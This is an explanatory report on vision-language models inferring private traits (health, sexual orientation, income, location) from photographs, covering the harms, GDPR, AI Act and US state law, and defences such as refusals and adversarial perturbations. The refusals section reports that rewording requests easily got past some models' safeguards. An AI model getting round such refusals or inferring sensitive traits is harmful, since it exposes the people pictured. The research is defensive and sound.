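A correct guess about sexual orientation can seriously harm a gay teenager whose parents would throw him out, or a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality. The results on dating photographs show that this could happen, but they are not evidence that it has.

In one of the most publicised cases of a company inferring an intimate fact, the American retailer Target analysed shopping records, rather than photographs, to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum attributes the shock partly to people discovering that an ordinary department store could do this, and partly to some of the purchases having no obvious connection to pregnancy. A customer reading her own receipts wouldn't have known which items suggested she was pregnant, and the owner of a photograph similarly wouldn't know which details to worry about.

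Fraud is easier when the caller knows something that a stranger shouldn't. One of Priva-See's guesses included a participant's car insurer, car model, policy dates and policy number, which would greatly help someone impersonate the insurer. The app almost certainly read these details rather than inferring them. Inferred traits could also be used for fraud. For example, a seller of fake cures could use inferred illnesses to decide whom to contact.

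Employers, landlords and insurers can also act on a correct guess without saying so. ProPublica reported in 2018 that health insurers were gathering personal details that could raise people's rates. Using photographs for this is feasible but not documented. An employer could also use personality scores like those Guenzel and colleagues derived from LinkedIn portraits. A rejected applicant has little chance of connecting the rejection with a picture, so such cases would be hard to document even if they were common.

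### From a place to other traits

The location of a photograph can reveal other traits of the person who took it. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*, a February 2026 report from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that models can locate a picture even after its owner has removed the GPS coordinates. It lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details, often their address) among the immediate risks, and mentions gendered threats.

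A woman who has left a violent partner might post the view from her new balcony. Most location guesses that current models make from a single photo would be too far off for him to find her home. But he can try every photo on her account, and if a model places two of them on the same street, he would have reason to go and look there.

Sometimes the location of a photograph reveals the trait. If a model works out which building a waiting room is in, anyone can look up whether it is a cancer clinic or a fertility clinic. If it places someone at a political rally, their politics are fairly clear. Privacy International warns that location inference may discourage people from speaking out or assembling, and that companies might make money from it.

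Data brokers already sell location data from phones. According to Radway and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned the broker Gravy Analytics in 2024 for collecting and selling such data, even when users had not consented. The data came from roughly a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. The case did not involve photographs, but a broker that could reliably determine where pictures were taken could sell that location data too.

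A model may also apply a neighbourhood's average to one resident, as Priva-See did when it inferred people's incomes. In another explanation, it inferred from a neighbourhood's voting history and demographics that a participant was probably a Democrat, then cited the area's reputation for inclusivity as support for the participant possibly being involved in the LGBTQ+ community. The second inference is much weaker than the first, because most people in an inclusive neighbourhood are straight.

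### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess does less damage if the person can see it and correct it. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement that its assistant could draw on users' own data, gives an example of a likely mistake. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photographs of a user at a golf course that they love golf, when they are there because their son plays. The user can correct that mistake, but someone whose insurer has bought a false diagnosis can't correct it because they don't know it exists.

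The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Lithuanian data-protection authority about Whitebridge AI, a company that sells reports on people's online presence. The reports include photographs from social media and a list of supposed personality traits. Whitebridge claimed in August 2025 that users had searched for about 2.6 million people and that it had generated 560,000 reports.

Two people searched for their own names on Whitebridge's site and found that anyone could buy a report about them. According to *Whitebridge.ai* (2025), noyb's statement about the complaint, the group bought both reports and found a false warning of "sexual nudity" in one and of "dangerous political content" in the other. When the two people asked for corrections, Whitebridge demanded a qualified electronic signature, a certified form of digital identification that neither of them had, saying that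 AI had made forged documents too convincing. noyb notes that the company did not require buyers to prove their identity.

The complaint also says Whitebridge promotes its service for hiring decisions. An employer who saw either warning might quietly drop the applicant. In its privacy notice, Whitebridge maintains that it uses publicly available sources and processes data lawfully. The Record's *European AI company’s ‘reputation reports’ are inaccurate and illegal, watchdog claims* also presents the errors as allegations. The complaint is not evidence that a model inferred anything from the photographs, since the reports also draw on text, and noyb itself says much of the output seems rather random.

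The website They See Your Photos, a public demonstration, has produced wrong descriptions from photographs alone. Visitors upload a picture, and Google's software describes it in three paragraphs. Ente, which offers an alternative to Google Photos, launched the site in late 2024. According to PetaPixel's *This Website Reveals What Google's AI Can Learn From Your Photos* (2024), the idea arose after Ente's founder had struggled to explain to the public why they should rethink their reliance on Google's service. Wired, quoted in beSpacific's *Website Shows How Much Google's AI Can Glean From Your Photos*, calls the site a marketing stunt and says that Ente's prompt asks for small details.

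The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes found the site's descriptions "laughably wrong". The site described him as a conservative who supported traditional values, was not adventurous and avoided exercise. One person's complaint is not enough to judge how often the site is wrong, but his description is typical in listing traits that a single picture could hardly establish.

The founder uploaded a selfie with his wife and daughter at a temple in Indonesia. According to The Click's *This Website Shows How Much Google’s AI Can Glean From Your Photos* (2024), the model identified his wife's watch as a Casio F-91W and added that people commonly associate the watch with Islamic extremists. Ente then changed the prompt to make the output "slightly more wholesome but still spooky". Almost none of the people who wear this cheap, popular watch are extremists, even if some extremists do wear it.

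On a demonstration site, the remark was only embarrassing. But a border officer could run a traveller's photographs through a similar model, get the same sentence, and question the traveller for longer because of it, without the traveller ever learning why.

### Why low accuracy does not make guessing harmless

A method that is usually wrong can still do damage, depending on who bears the consequences of its errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 out of 10,000 people have diabetes, and a model picks out 1,000 people as probably diabetic but is right about only 200 of them. The list is wrong about four people in five, yet it contains about twice as many people with diabetes as a random list of the same length would.

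This list would help a fraudster who sells fake diabetes cures. It doubles the number of patients he reaches, and the 800 errors only waste some of his messages. A life insurer might use the same list to add $100 a year to each person's premium, which would overcharge 800 people without diabetes by a total of $80,000 a year. These customers could in principle switch insurers, but they don't know they are paying extra for an illness they don't have.

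The fraud mainly harms people the model classifies correctly, while most people who pay the surcharge have been misclassified. A more accurate model would help people who are wrongly surcharged but put more people at risk of fraud.

Buyers don't seem to insist on accuracy either. In the audit by Neumann and colleagues, data brokers sold labels for men in a particular age range that were little or no better than chance. A model with low average accuracy can also give some reliable answers, as Gemini did when it guessed people's occupations from video frames.

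Software can also repeat a mistake more consistently than people do. One landlord may wrongly decide from a photograph that an applicant is poor, but the next may disagree. If both use the same model with the same photograph, they will probably get the same wrong answer, and the applicant may have trouble finding a home.

### The case that most guesses do little damage

But many guesses about people are trivial. Priva-See described one participant as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably dependents, which fits millions of Americans. Other guesses were about facts that people publish themselves, and some participants were not bothered by guesses about jobs they listed on LinkedIn. Most of these guesses do not violate contextual integrity.

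A weak guess may also be no good reason to treat a person differently. In the earlier example of screening for depression, a flag raised the probability that someone had the condition from 6.7 to 8.7 percent. An employer who understood this would ignore the flag, but the employer may see only the word "depressed" in a profile, without the 8.7 percent figure.

A guess that nobody reads and no system acts on does no practical harm, however sensitive its subject. Priva-See's 198 guesses about medical conditions don't amount to 198 injuries, because participants chose which guesses to share with the researchers, who gave no participant's data to companies or data brokers. A company that stores its guesses creates a longer-lasting risk. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of location data from Gravy Analytics, including data from pregnancy-tracking apps, according to Radway and colleagues. Stored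 guesses could leak in the same way even if the company has never used them, or pass to a new owner if the company is sold.

The opposing view is therefore right about a large share of guesses, perhaps most. It is less convincing as a reason to permit guessing in general, because neither the person in the photograph nor the company can be sure in advance which guesses will stay unused.

### Exposure through other people's photographs

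Someone who never posts a picture can still appear in other people's. *More than Meets the Eye* (2025) cites an estimate that people share 14 billion images a day on social networks and messaging apps, many of which show friends and family. In the selfie from Indonesia, the model linked the wife's watch to extremism, but her husband had uploaded the picture.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) describes this as interdependent privacy, in which one person's privacy depends on what other people share. It cites a framework by Kamleitner and Mitchell with three conditions for protecting someone else's information: people have to realise that they are passing it on, recognise that the other person has a stake in it, and act accordingly. Inference from photographs makes the first condition hard to meet, because a considerate friend who might crop out a hospital letter wouldn't think that a watch could also reveal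 something private.

Relatives are especially exposed because their lives overlap with the phone owner's. One of Priva-See's guesses was that a participant, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition. The participant rated the guess accurate, but the child had not agreed to the analysis. Names of users, friends or relatives appeared in 2.3 percent of the guesses, which would make the people described easy to find.

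Strict privacy settings may not protect people either. One of the two people in the Whitebridge complaint had a private Instagram account, visible only to followers he had approved. According to noyb, the company still listed the account as a source for his report. The complaint doesn't establish whether Whitebridge accessed the account, or how it could have.

Large companies now ask for pictures that people have not posted. Perez (2025), in *Facebook's AI can now suggest edits to the photos*, reports that Meta extended an optional feature to all Facebook users in the United States and Canada in October 2025. If users accept, Facebook processes unpublished photographs from their phones on its own servers and suggests collages, recaps and edits. According to Digital Camera World's *If the Facebook app wants Meta's AI to access my iPhone's camera*, Meta tells users in the request that the uploads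 will be "ongoing" and that it won't use the pictures to target advertisements. The article adds that Meta's AI terms allow the company to "retain and use" personal information that people share.

An article from The Verge, reposted by Storyfa, quotes Meta as saying that suggestions may draw on themes such as weddings and graduations. To offer these, Meta's software has to recognise that a picture shows a wedding, and it could then easily infer that someone has married. Meta's access to the photos and its sorting of them by theme are documented. It could also use them to build profiles of people's traits, but that use is not documented, and Meta's promise about advertisements makes one obvious motive for it less likely.

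Tinder's plans involve trait inference more directly. 404 Media's *Tinder Plans to Let AI Scan Your Camera Roll* reports that the dating app intended to scan users' photographs to work out their interests and values, and planned to launch the feature in the United States in spring 2026. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder’s New AI Features Scan Camera Rolls for Vibe Insights* adds that the feature is optional, analyses pictures on the phone, uploads only selected ones and deletes unused conclusions within 90 days. These precautions address much of the risk to the user, who may also benefit from a better profile. But Tinder asks only the user for permission, and a camera roll includes pictures of family, friends and former partners.

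## How the law treats inferred traits

Suppose Anna, whose metformin box stood behind the birthday cake, lives in the European Union and has let the photo-sharing app access her whole camera roll. The app finds the box in several pictures and adds "probably diabetic" to her account. The main law that applies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed most uses of personal data in the EU since May 2018.

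### Whether the guess is health data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information doesn't have to be true or come from the person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments count too. A model's guess about a trait is therefore personal data if it is attached to someone's account, but not if it is about a picture of a kitchen that nobody could trace to its owner.

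Article 9 gives stricter protection to special category data. This covers health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Companies may not process such data, which includes storing it, unless an exception applies. Occupation, income and personality are not on the list.

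"Probably diabetic" is plainly a statement about health. Three CJEU rulings leave the company little room to object that it is only a guess, that it may be wrong, or that the tablets may belong to Anna's husband.

The first, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), was about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. It required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of any spouse or partner. A partner's name can show that an official is gay, even though the name itself is not sensitive. The CJEU held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which could suggest that the second group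 requires a more direct link. The court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal".

In 2023 the CJEU ruled in case C-252/21 on Meta's practice of collecting data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and linking it to their accounts. It held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies if the data allows sensitive information to be revealed about the user or anyone else, whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. Article 9 therefore covers a diagnosis inferred about a user or the user's husband, even if it is false.

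The third ruling, in case C-21/23, is the closest to the case of the metformin box. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, where customers entered their names, delivery addresses and order details. In *ND v DR* (2024), the CJEU ruled that this information is health data, because it is enough that data can reveal someone's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". An order links a medicine, the condition it treats and an identifiable person, and it counts as health data even if the customer is only probably the one who will take the medicine. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had concluded that the orders were not health data because they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the customer's health (Fratini, 2024). A picture of metformin in Anna's kitchen provides the same link as an order,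 though with more doubt about whose tablets they are.

None of the three rulings requires an inference to reach a minimum probability of being correct. An app that recorded "probably depressed" on evidence as weak as the Instagram classifier's would still be processing health data, because wrong information about a person's health also counts as health data. It is much less clear whether a user's grey and bluish photographs are health data before anyone analyses them.

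### A camera roll with one sensitive picture

In its Meta ruling, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing the whole set unless an exception applies. On a literal reading, one picture of a box of metformin, a diabetes drug, could bring an entire camera roll under Article 9, and nearly every photo-backup service would need an exception.

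The GDPR's preamble, by contrast, states that photographs should not systematically count as special category data, although the reason it gives concerns only biometrics. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took a middle position in its guidelines on video, treating footage of someone in a wheelchair as ordinary personal data until somebody processes it to deduce a health condition. This approach is workable, but it depends on the company's purpose, which the CJEU considers irrelevant. The uncertainty doesn't help Anna's app, because the app did infer the trait.

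The company would need an exception, most obviously explicit consent. Tapping "Allow access to photos" is not explicit consent to a diagnosis. The CJEU requires the company to have explained the specific characteristics and purposes of the processing accurately, comprehensively and in a way that is easy to understand.

Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU interprets this strictly, requiring that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data available to the general public. If Anna posts a photo of her kitchen on a public account, she makes the picture public, but it is hard to argue that she meant to publish a diagnosis. The exception applies only to data about the person who made it public, so her post could not remove her husband's protection.

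The company needs no such exception to guess Anna's job. It could rely on its "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's ordinary grounds for using personal data. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary of the Meta ruling by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists the conditions. The company must have told users what its interest is, the processing must be strictly necessary for that interest, and the users' own interests and rights must not outweigh it.

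### Notice, access and correction

When the company collects Anna's data, it must tell her what it will use the data for. An insurer that buys the guess must normally tell her within a month what kind of data it holds and where the data came from. Anna can also ask either company for a copy of her data, including inferred data.

Correcting an inference is more difficult. The GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate data corrected, but "70 percent likely to be diabetic" isn't clearly inaccurate just because Anna is healthy. *Nowak* is of little help, since the judges held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data and that exam candidates can't use the right to correction to change their wrong answers. Anna would also have to reveal her actual health to a company that had no business knowing it. She would do better to demand deletion, arguing that the company had no lawful basis for the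 guess.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. If the insurer raised Anna's premium almost automatically because of the app's guess, the company behind the app could not simply blame the insurer.

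These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that the guess exists, but others can sometimes act instead. *ND v DR* began when a rival pharmacist sued, and the CJEU confirmed that national law may let competitors bring such cases under unfair-competition rules. Non-profit groups can also file complaints, as noyb did about Whitebridge.

### Guesses made at home

The GDPR does not apply to a person's use of data in "a purely personal or household activity". Someone who uploads a neighbour's party picture to a chatbot and asks whether the neighbour is ill probably breaks no data-protection law, although the chatbot's provider must still comply with the GDPR. The exemption does not cover a manager who does the same with an employee's picture to decide on a promotion.

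The exemption for household activities usually no longer applies once someone publishes an inferred trait. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer wrote about her colleagues on a web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The CJEU held that the page was not a household activity because anyone on the internet could read it, and that the foot injury was health data.

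The exemption is sensible for families, but it can also cover the kind of stranger or former partner described earlier, who studies someone's photographs in private. Data-protection law does little to prevent this, though laws on stalking or harassment may apply once that person acts on what they learn.

### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that European data-protection law controls the data used in an analysis much better than the conclusions drawn from it. They base this partly on *Nowak* and on a 2014 case in which the CJEU refused to treat the legal analysis in an immigration file as the applicant's personal data. In both cases, the judges were reluctant to let people use data-protection law to challenge how others had assessed them.

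Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show three things:

- why the source data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
- that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

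The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

In Anna's case, the company would have to defend both looking for illness in kitchen pictures and using the result to price life insurance. It would also need its own evidence that the method works, because there seems to be no published accuracy figure for diagnoses from ordinary snapshots that it could cite.

One objection to the proposed right is that the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, so regulators could demand such evidence now. The three later rulings strengthen this objection for health and sexual orientation, but not for income or occupation, which Article 9 does not cover. The right would still help an applicant whom a landlord guesses to be poor.

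"Reasonable" is also a vague standard, and somebody would have to decide which inferences are acceptable. Companies might refuse to explain their methods by claiming trade secrets, a problem that Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge. To prove that its guesses are reliable, a company could have to collect real diagnoses to check them against. A very accurate guess about sexual orientation may be more dangerous than a poor one. The first two conditions are meant to stop such guesses however reliable they are, so these conditions seem more important than the third, but people are also most likely to disagree about them.

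### The attempt to narrow the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. An earlier leaked draft would have reversed much of the case law on indirect disclosure. Under that draft, data would have been special category data only if it "directly revealed" a trait such as health, according to the lawyer Ruth Boardman, quoted in *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* says visits to a health clinic would no longer have counted as sensitive, while an explicit statement such as "I am Muslim" still would. On that reading, Article 9 would have protected neither Anna's metformin picture nor the app's guess.

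The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The rest of the GDPR package is still under negotiation. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected a plan to narrow the definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Under that plan, a company could have sold an inferred trait, such as "user 48213, probably diabetic", and argued that the record was not personal data for a buyer who couldn't identify the user. Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which the institutions can negotiate a final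 text. Until they adopt one, the current GDPR and the three rulings apply.

One remaining proposal would let companies process some special category data while developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, this exception would apply only if a company does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. It could help a company whose training images happen to include pill bottles, but it should not help Anna's app, which was meant to detect illness. A general VLM that gives an unrequested diagnosis when a user asks about a cake would be a harder case.

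### The ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, in addition to the GDPR's rules on data. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned biometric categorisation systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to infer any of the following:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation.

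Health, occupation, income and personality are not on this list. The ban also applies only to systems that use biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a facial image. A pill bottle is not a characteristic of a person's body, so the ban would not cover the app's guess about Anna even if health were on the list. The Commission's guidelines also exclude categorisation by clothes or accessories.

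Software that infers sexual orientation from faces very probably falls under the ban despite this exclusion. Even if it relies largely on glasses, makeup and camera angle, as critics argue, it still processes a picture of the face to assign a person to a category. The ban also has no accuracy requirement, so a system that works only through stereotypes is as illegal as one that detects something real.

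The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the Act exempts systems developed only for scientific research. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt from the duties that apply to professional users, and the GDPR has a similar exemption.

The Act does not ban systems that infer health from a face, but they would probably count as "high-risk", because that class includes biometric categorisation by sensitive traits. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, test accuracy and allow human oversight. The class also includes AI for pricing life and health insurance, whatever data it uses. An insurer's pricing system could therefore be high-risk even if its information about Anna came from a picture of a box.

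These duties do not apply yet. A separate part of the omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744 on AI, moved their start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (law firm Legance, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation took effect. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that nothing already in force was rolled back and that the list of banned practices grew from eight to ten. The two additions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

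### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a photo app. If Anna lived in America, her protection would depend mainly on her state's laws.

California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to build a profile of someone. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see a business's own inferences about them, though the business need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm. Information about health or sexual orientation is "sensitive", and people can tell a business to limit its use, but the business doesn't have to ask before using it. The law exempts most small businesses, and its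 right to deletion covers information collected from the consumer, which arguably excludes a business's own inferences.

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from non-health information, including with machine learning, and treats inferring such data as collecting it. A company needs consent unless the inference is necessary for something the person asked for, and selling the data requires a separate signed authorisation. People can sue over violations, and small companies are not exempt. However, the Act doesn't protect people in their role as employees, and it doesn't cover guesses about income or occupation.

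Colorado's privacy rules require companies to get consent before making "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions about a person's health, race or ethnicity, religion, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Companies can make these inferences about adults and teenagers without consent only if the purpose is obvious from the context and they delete the inference within 24 hours, share it with nobody and use it for nothing else. The list doesn't include politics or occupation, smaller companies are often exempt, and individuals can't sue under the law.

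Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of face scans, not the traits inferred from them. A company must give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more if it doesn't. The definition excludes photographs, but courts have applied the law to face scans made from photographs. The law would not cover a trait inferred from a photograph's background, such as a kitchen. It might not cover every trait inferred from a face either, because a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that numbers derived from a face fall outside the law if they can't identify the person. A system that estimated health without being able to recognise anyone might therefore fall outside the law.

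### Four guesses compared

The table assumes that a company large enough for each law to apply makes the guess about an identifiable adult customer, without consent.

| Law | Health from an object | Health from a face | Occupation from clothing | Sexual orientation from a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with an ordinary legal ground | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
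| EU AI Act | No biometric rule; high-risk if used to price life or health insurance | Probably high-risk, with duties from December 2027 | No biometric rule; high-risk if used in hiring | Banned |
| California | Allowed; person can limit use | Allowed; person can limit use | Allowed; person can ask to see it if it is in a profile | Allowed; person can limit use |
| Washington | Needs consent unless necessary for a requested service | Needs consent unless necessary for a requested service | Not covered | Covered only if the face data can identify the person |
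| Colorado | Needs consent, with a narrow exception | Needs consent, with a narrow exception | No consent needed | Needs consent, with a narrow exception |
| Illinois | Not covered | Scan needs a written release if it can identify the person | Not covered | Scan needs a written release if it can identify the person |

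## Refusals, altered images and limits on photo access

Technical protections could prevent some guesses that the law can't. AI companies can train models to refuse certain questions, and photo owners can alter their pictures so that models won't answer questions about them. Software can warn people before they share something revealing, and phones can limit which photos an app receives.

### Refusals

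A refusal leaves the photograph unchanged, so it protects people only from those who use that model and ask in a way that triggers the refusal. Tömekçe and colleagues found that the safeguards of some 2024 models rejected up to 54.5 percent of plainly worded requests, but that rewording the requests easily got round them. The researchers informed OpenAI and Google before publishing. Refusals this sensitive to wording mostly stop people who are only idly curious.

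A model can also refuse a direct question about a trait but mention that trait when describing a picture. *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Swetha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,200 pictures of people, asking models directly about age, gender, race, eye colour and weight, and separately asking them to describe each picture. Its supplement reports that GPT-4o refused every direct question, even when the prompt told it not to refuse, but about 64 percent of its descriptions mentioned at least one of the five traits. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused only 2.4 percent of the plain direct questions, and about 95 percent of its descriptions mentioned a trait.

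Kim and colleagues traced the problem to training data. They counted more than 400,000 references to gender and 54,000 to age in the public training data of LLaVA, an open VLM. They had GPT-4o replace the answers to questions about any of the five traits with refusals. When an answer mentioned a trait unprompted, GPT-4o made the wording neutral, so "a young Asian man" reading a book became "a person" reading a book. It left the rest of the data unchanged.

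The researchers then trained a model on the cleaned data, and trained the same design on the original data with the same settings.

| Training data for the 7-billion-parameter model | Refused direct questions | Refused when told not to refuse | Descriptions with none of the five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Cleaned | 98.5% | 96.3% | 91.6% |

Because only the data differed, this is good evidence that the cleaning caused the change. The cleaning did little harm to other abilities. On four general tests without questions about people, the model trained on cleaned data lost less than a point on two and gained one to three points on the others. In a sample of 500 training examples, people found one of the traits in 146, and GPT-4o had correctly rewritten 132 of those but not the other 14.

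All five traits are visible on a person's body, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cleaned model would refuse to infer a job from a desk or an illness from a pill bottle. Extending the method to jobs would be harder because a model that never learned to mention occupations couldn't say that a picture shows a nurse taking someone's blood pressure, which is often the main thing a user wants to know.

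Instructing a model to keep such traits private did much less. Four open models given this instruction still answered most direct questions. The exact refusal rates depend on which AI model judged the answers. GPT classified 29 percent of one model's answers about weight as refusals, while Gemini classified 92 percent that way. Part of the difficulty is that refusal and abstention can look alike. InternVL 3 appeared to refuse 63 percent of direct questions, but Kim and colleagues found that it often said only that the trait was difficult to determine from the image. It might well answer if shown a clearer picture.

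*Multi-PA* (2024) found that, after receiving safety instructions, some models refused more sensitive questions but became worse at identifying which questions were sensitive.

### What refusals cost, and whom they don't bind

Refusals are a particular problem for blind people who use VLMs to find out what is around them. A sighted person can see that the visitor at the door is an elderly woman, but a model trained like Safe-LLaVA would describe her only as a person. A refusal would also not have helped the people in the VizWiz-Priv study who wanted to know which pills a bottle held. The same question about a stranger's pill bottle could invade that person's privacy, and the model usually cannot determine whose bottle it is.

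Providers can also forbid inference in their usage rules, which leaves room for legitimate uses. But Radway and colleagues found gaps in the rules of two large companies. Apple's rules for developers using its on-device model do not explicitly prohibit extracting sensitive information about users. Google's rules for generative AI prohibit handling personal data "without legally-required consent", but an app like Priva-See has the user's consent to read the photographs. The researchers knew of no Google rule that specifically prohibits using Gemini to infer private information. A clearer rule would give these companies grounds to block an app, though they would still have to discover what the app was doing.

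Refusals and usage rules do little to limit the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The provider can't see the questions, and someone who wants answers can choose a model that doesn't refuse or retrain one to stop refusing. Priva-See ran on open models. The cleaned version of LLaVA doesn't protect people from someone who downloads the original.

### How an altered image triggers a refusal

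Photo owners can't control which model a stranger uses, but they can alter a picture before posting it. Some methods add a perturbation, a small change to the pixels that people barely notice but that changes a model's answers. *Who Can See Through You?* describes a method that aims to make a vision-language model (VLM) refuse private questions while still answering ordinary ones. The ordinary answers matter because social networks also use such models to tag and recommend pictures.

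The program needs a complete copy of the VLM to calculate how each pixel affects the answer. It also needs a few private questions about the picture, such as what its owner earns, and some ordinary ones. It then measures two losses, numbers that it tries to make as small as possible.

The privacy loss is the average, over the private questions, of

−log P(refusal | altered picture, question)

where P is the probability that the model gives a reply such as "Unknown". If that probability is 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. If it rises to 90 percent, the loss falls to 0.1.

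The utility loss is the average, over the ordinary questions, of

log P(refusal | altered picture, question)

Without the minus sign, the loss falls as refusals become less likely, from −0.1 at a refusal probability of 90 percent to −4.6 at 1 percent.

The program adds the two together, giving the privacy loss a weight of 0.6 and the utility loss a weight of 0.4. It then repeats these steps:

1. It calculates the gradient, which shows whether raising each colour value in the picture slightly would raise or lower the combined loss.
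2. It moves every colour value by half a level in the direction that lowers the loss. (Digital pictures usually store red, green and blue as levels from 0 to 255.)
3. It pulls back any value that has moved more than 6 levels from the original, so a red value of 120 always stays between 114 and 126.

In symbols, the update rule is

new picture = limit(old picture − 0.5 × sign(gradient))

where "limit" is the third step. Every 80 rounds, the program checks the model's actual answers. It stops once the model refuses all the private questions and answers all the ordinary ones, or after 1,200 rounds.

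With a weight of 0.4 on the privacy loss and 0.6 on the utility loss, one model answered 38 percent of private questions instead of 24 percent, and hardly any more of the ordinary ones. A possible reason, judging from the formulas, is that the privacy loss can't fall below zero but the utility loss can fall without limit, so a program that gives the utility loss too much weight may keep reducing the probability of refusals that are already unlikely.

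### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on VPI-COCO, their public set of 522 everyday pictures with 2,709 private and 4,149 ordinary questions. They made a separate altered version of each picture for each of three older open models.

| Model | Private questions answered, original | Private questions answered, altered | Ordinary questions answered, original | Ordinary questions answered, altered |
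|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% | 13.6% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% | 24.8% | 93.4% | 88.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives averages of 17.3 percent for private questions and 92.6 percent for ordinary ones after alteration, but the averages in this table are 20.6 and 91.3 percent.)

The method worked far better than masking private regions or encrypting the picture, which left the models answering 58 to 70 percent of private questions and damaged the pictures more. The published measure of image quality implies that pixel values typically changed by about 4.5 levels out of 255. Most people wouldn't notice that in a photo of a cluttered kitchen, though it might show as faint grain in a clear sky.

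The result for InstructBLIP is better than a photo owner should expect, because it covers only the private questions that the program had used while altering the pictures. InstructBLIP answered 31.6 percent of the private questions that the program hadn't used, and Otter answered 36.0 percent. These figures are more realistic because a photo owner won't know a stranger's questions in advance.

Occupation was among the hardest traits to protect. The answer rate fell from 93–100 percent to about 32 percent for questions about jobs, and from 90–94 percent to 19–24 percent for questions about health. The researchers suggest that clothing and work scenes are especially strong clues to a job.

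VPI-COCO doesn't record people's actual traits, so these percentages count wrong answers as well as right ones. If the remaining answers are mostly the easy ones, the method may prevent many wrong guesses and fewer right ones.

### Other models and compressed copies

A perturbation usually works only on the model that the program used to create it, so someone who gets a refusal from one model can try another. When the researchers altered pictures for BLIP2 or InstructBLIP and showed them to Otter, it still answered about 93 percent of the private questions that the program hadn't used, about as many as for unaltered pictures. Pictures altered for InstructBLIP had some effect on BLIP2, which has a similar design, but BLIP2 still answered 66 percent of the questions.

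In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tried harder to protect pictures from unfamiliar models. Their program finds two patterns in a model's internal activations, one associated with descriptions that leave out physical traits and one with refusals. It then changes the pixels to push the activations towards those patterns, rather than targeting particular answers. The method covers the same five physical traits as Safe-LLaVA, so it wasn't tested on hiding jobs or illnesses.

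The main test counted the words in models' descriptions that reveal these traits. The count fell by 60 to 86 percent on the models used to create the perturbations, but by much less on commercial models that the program had never used. The ranges below cover perturbations made with two different open models.

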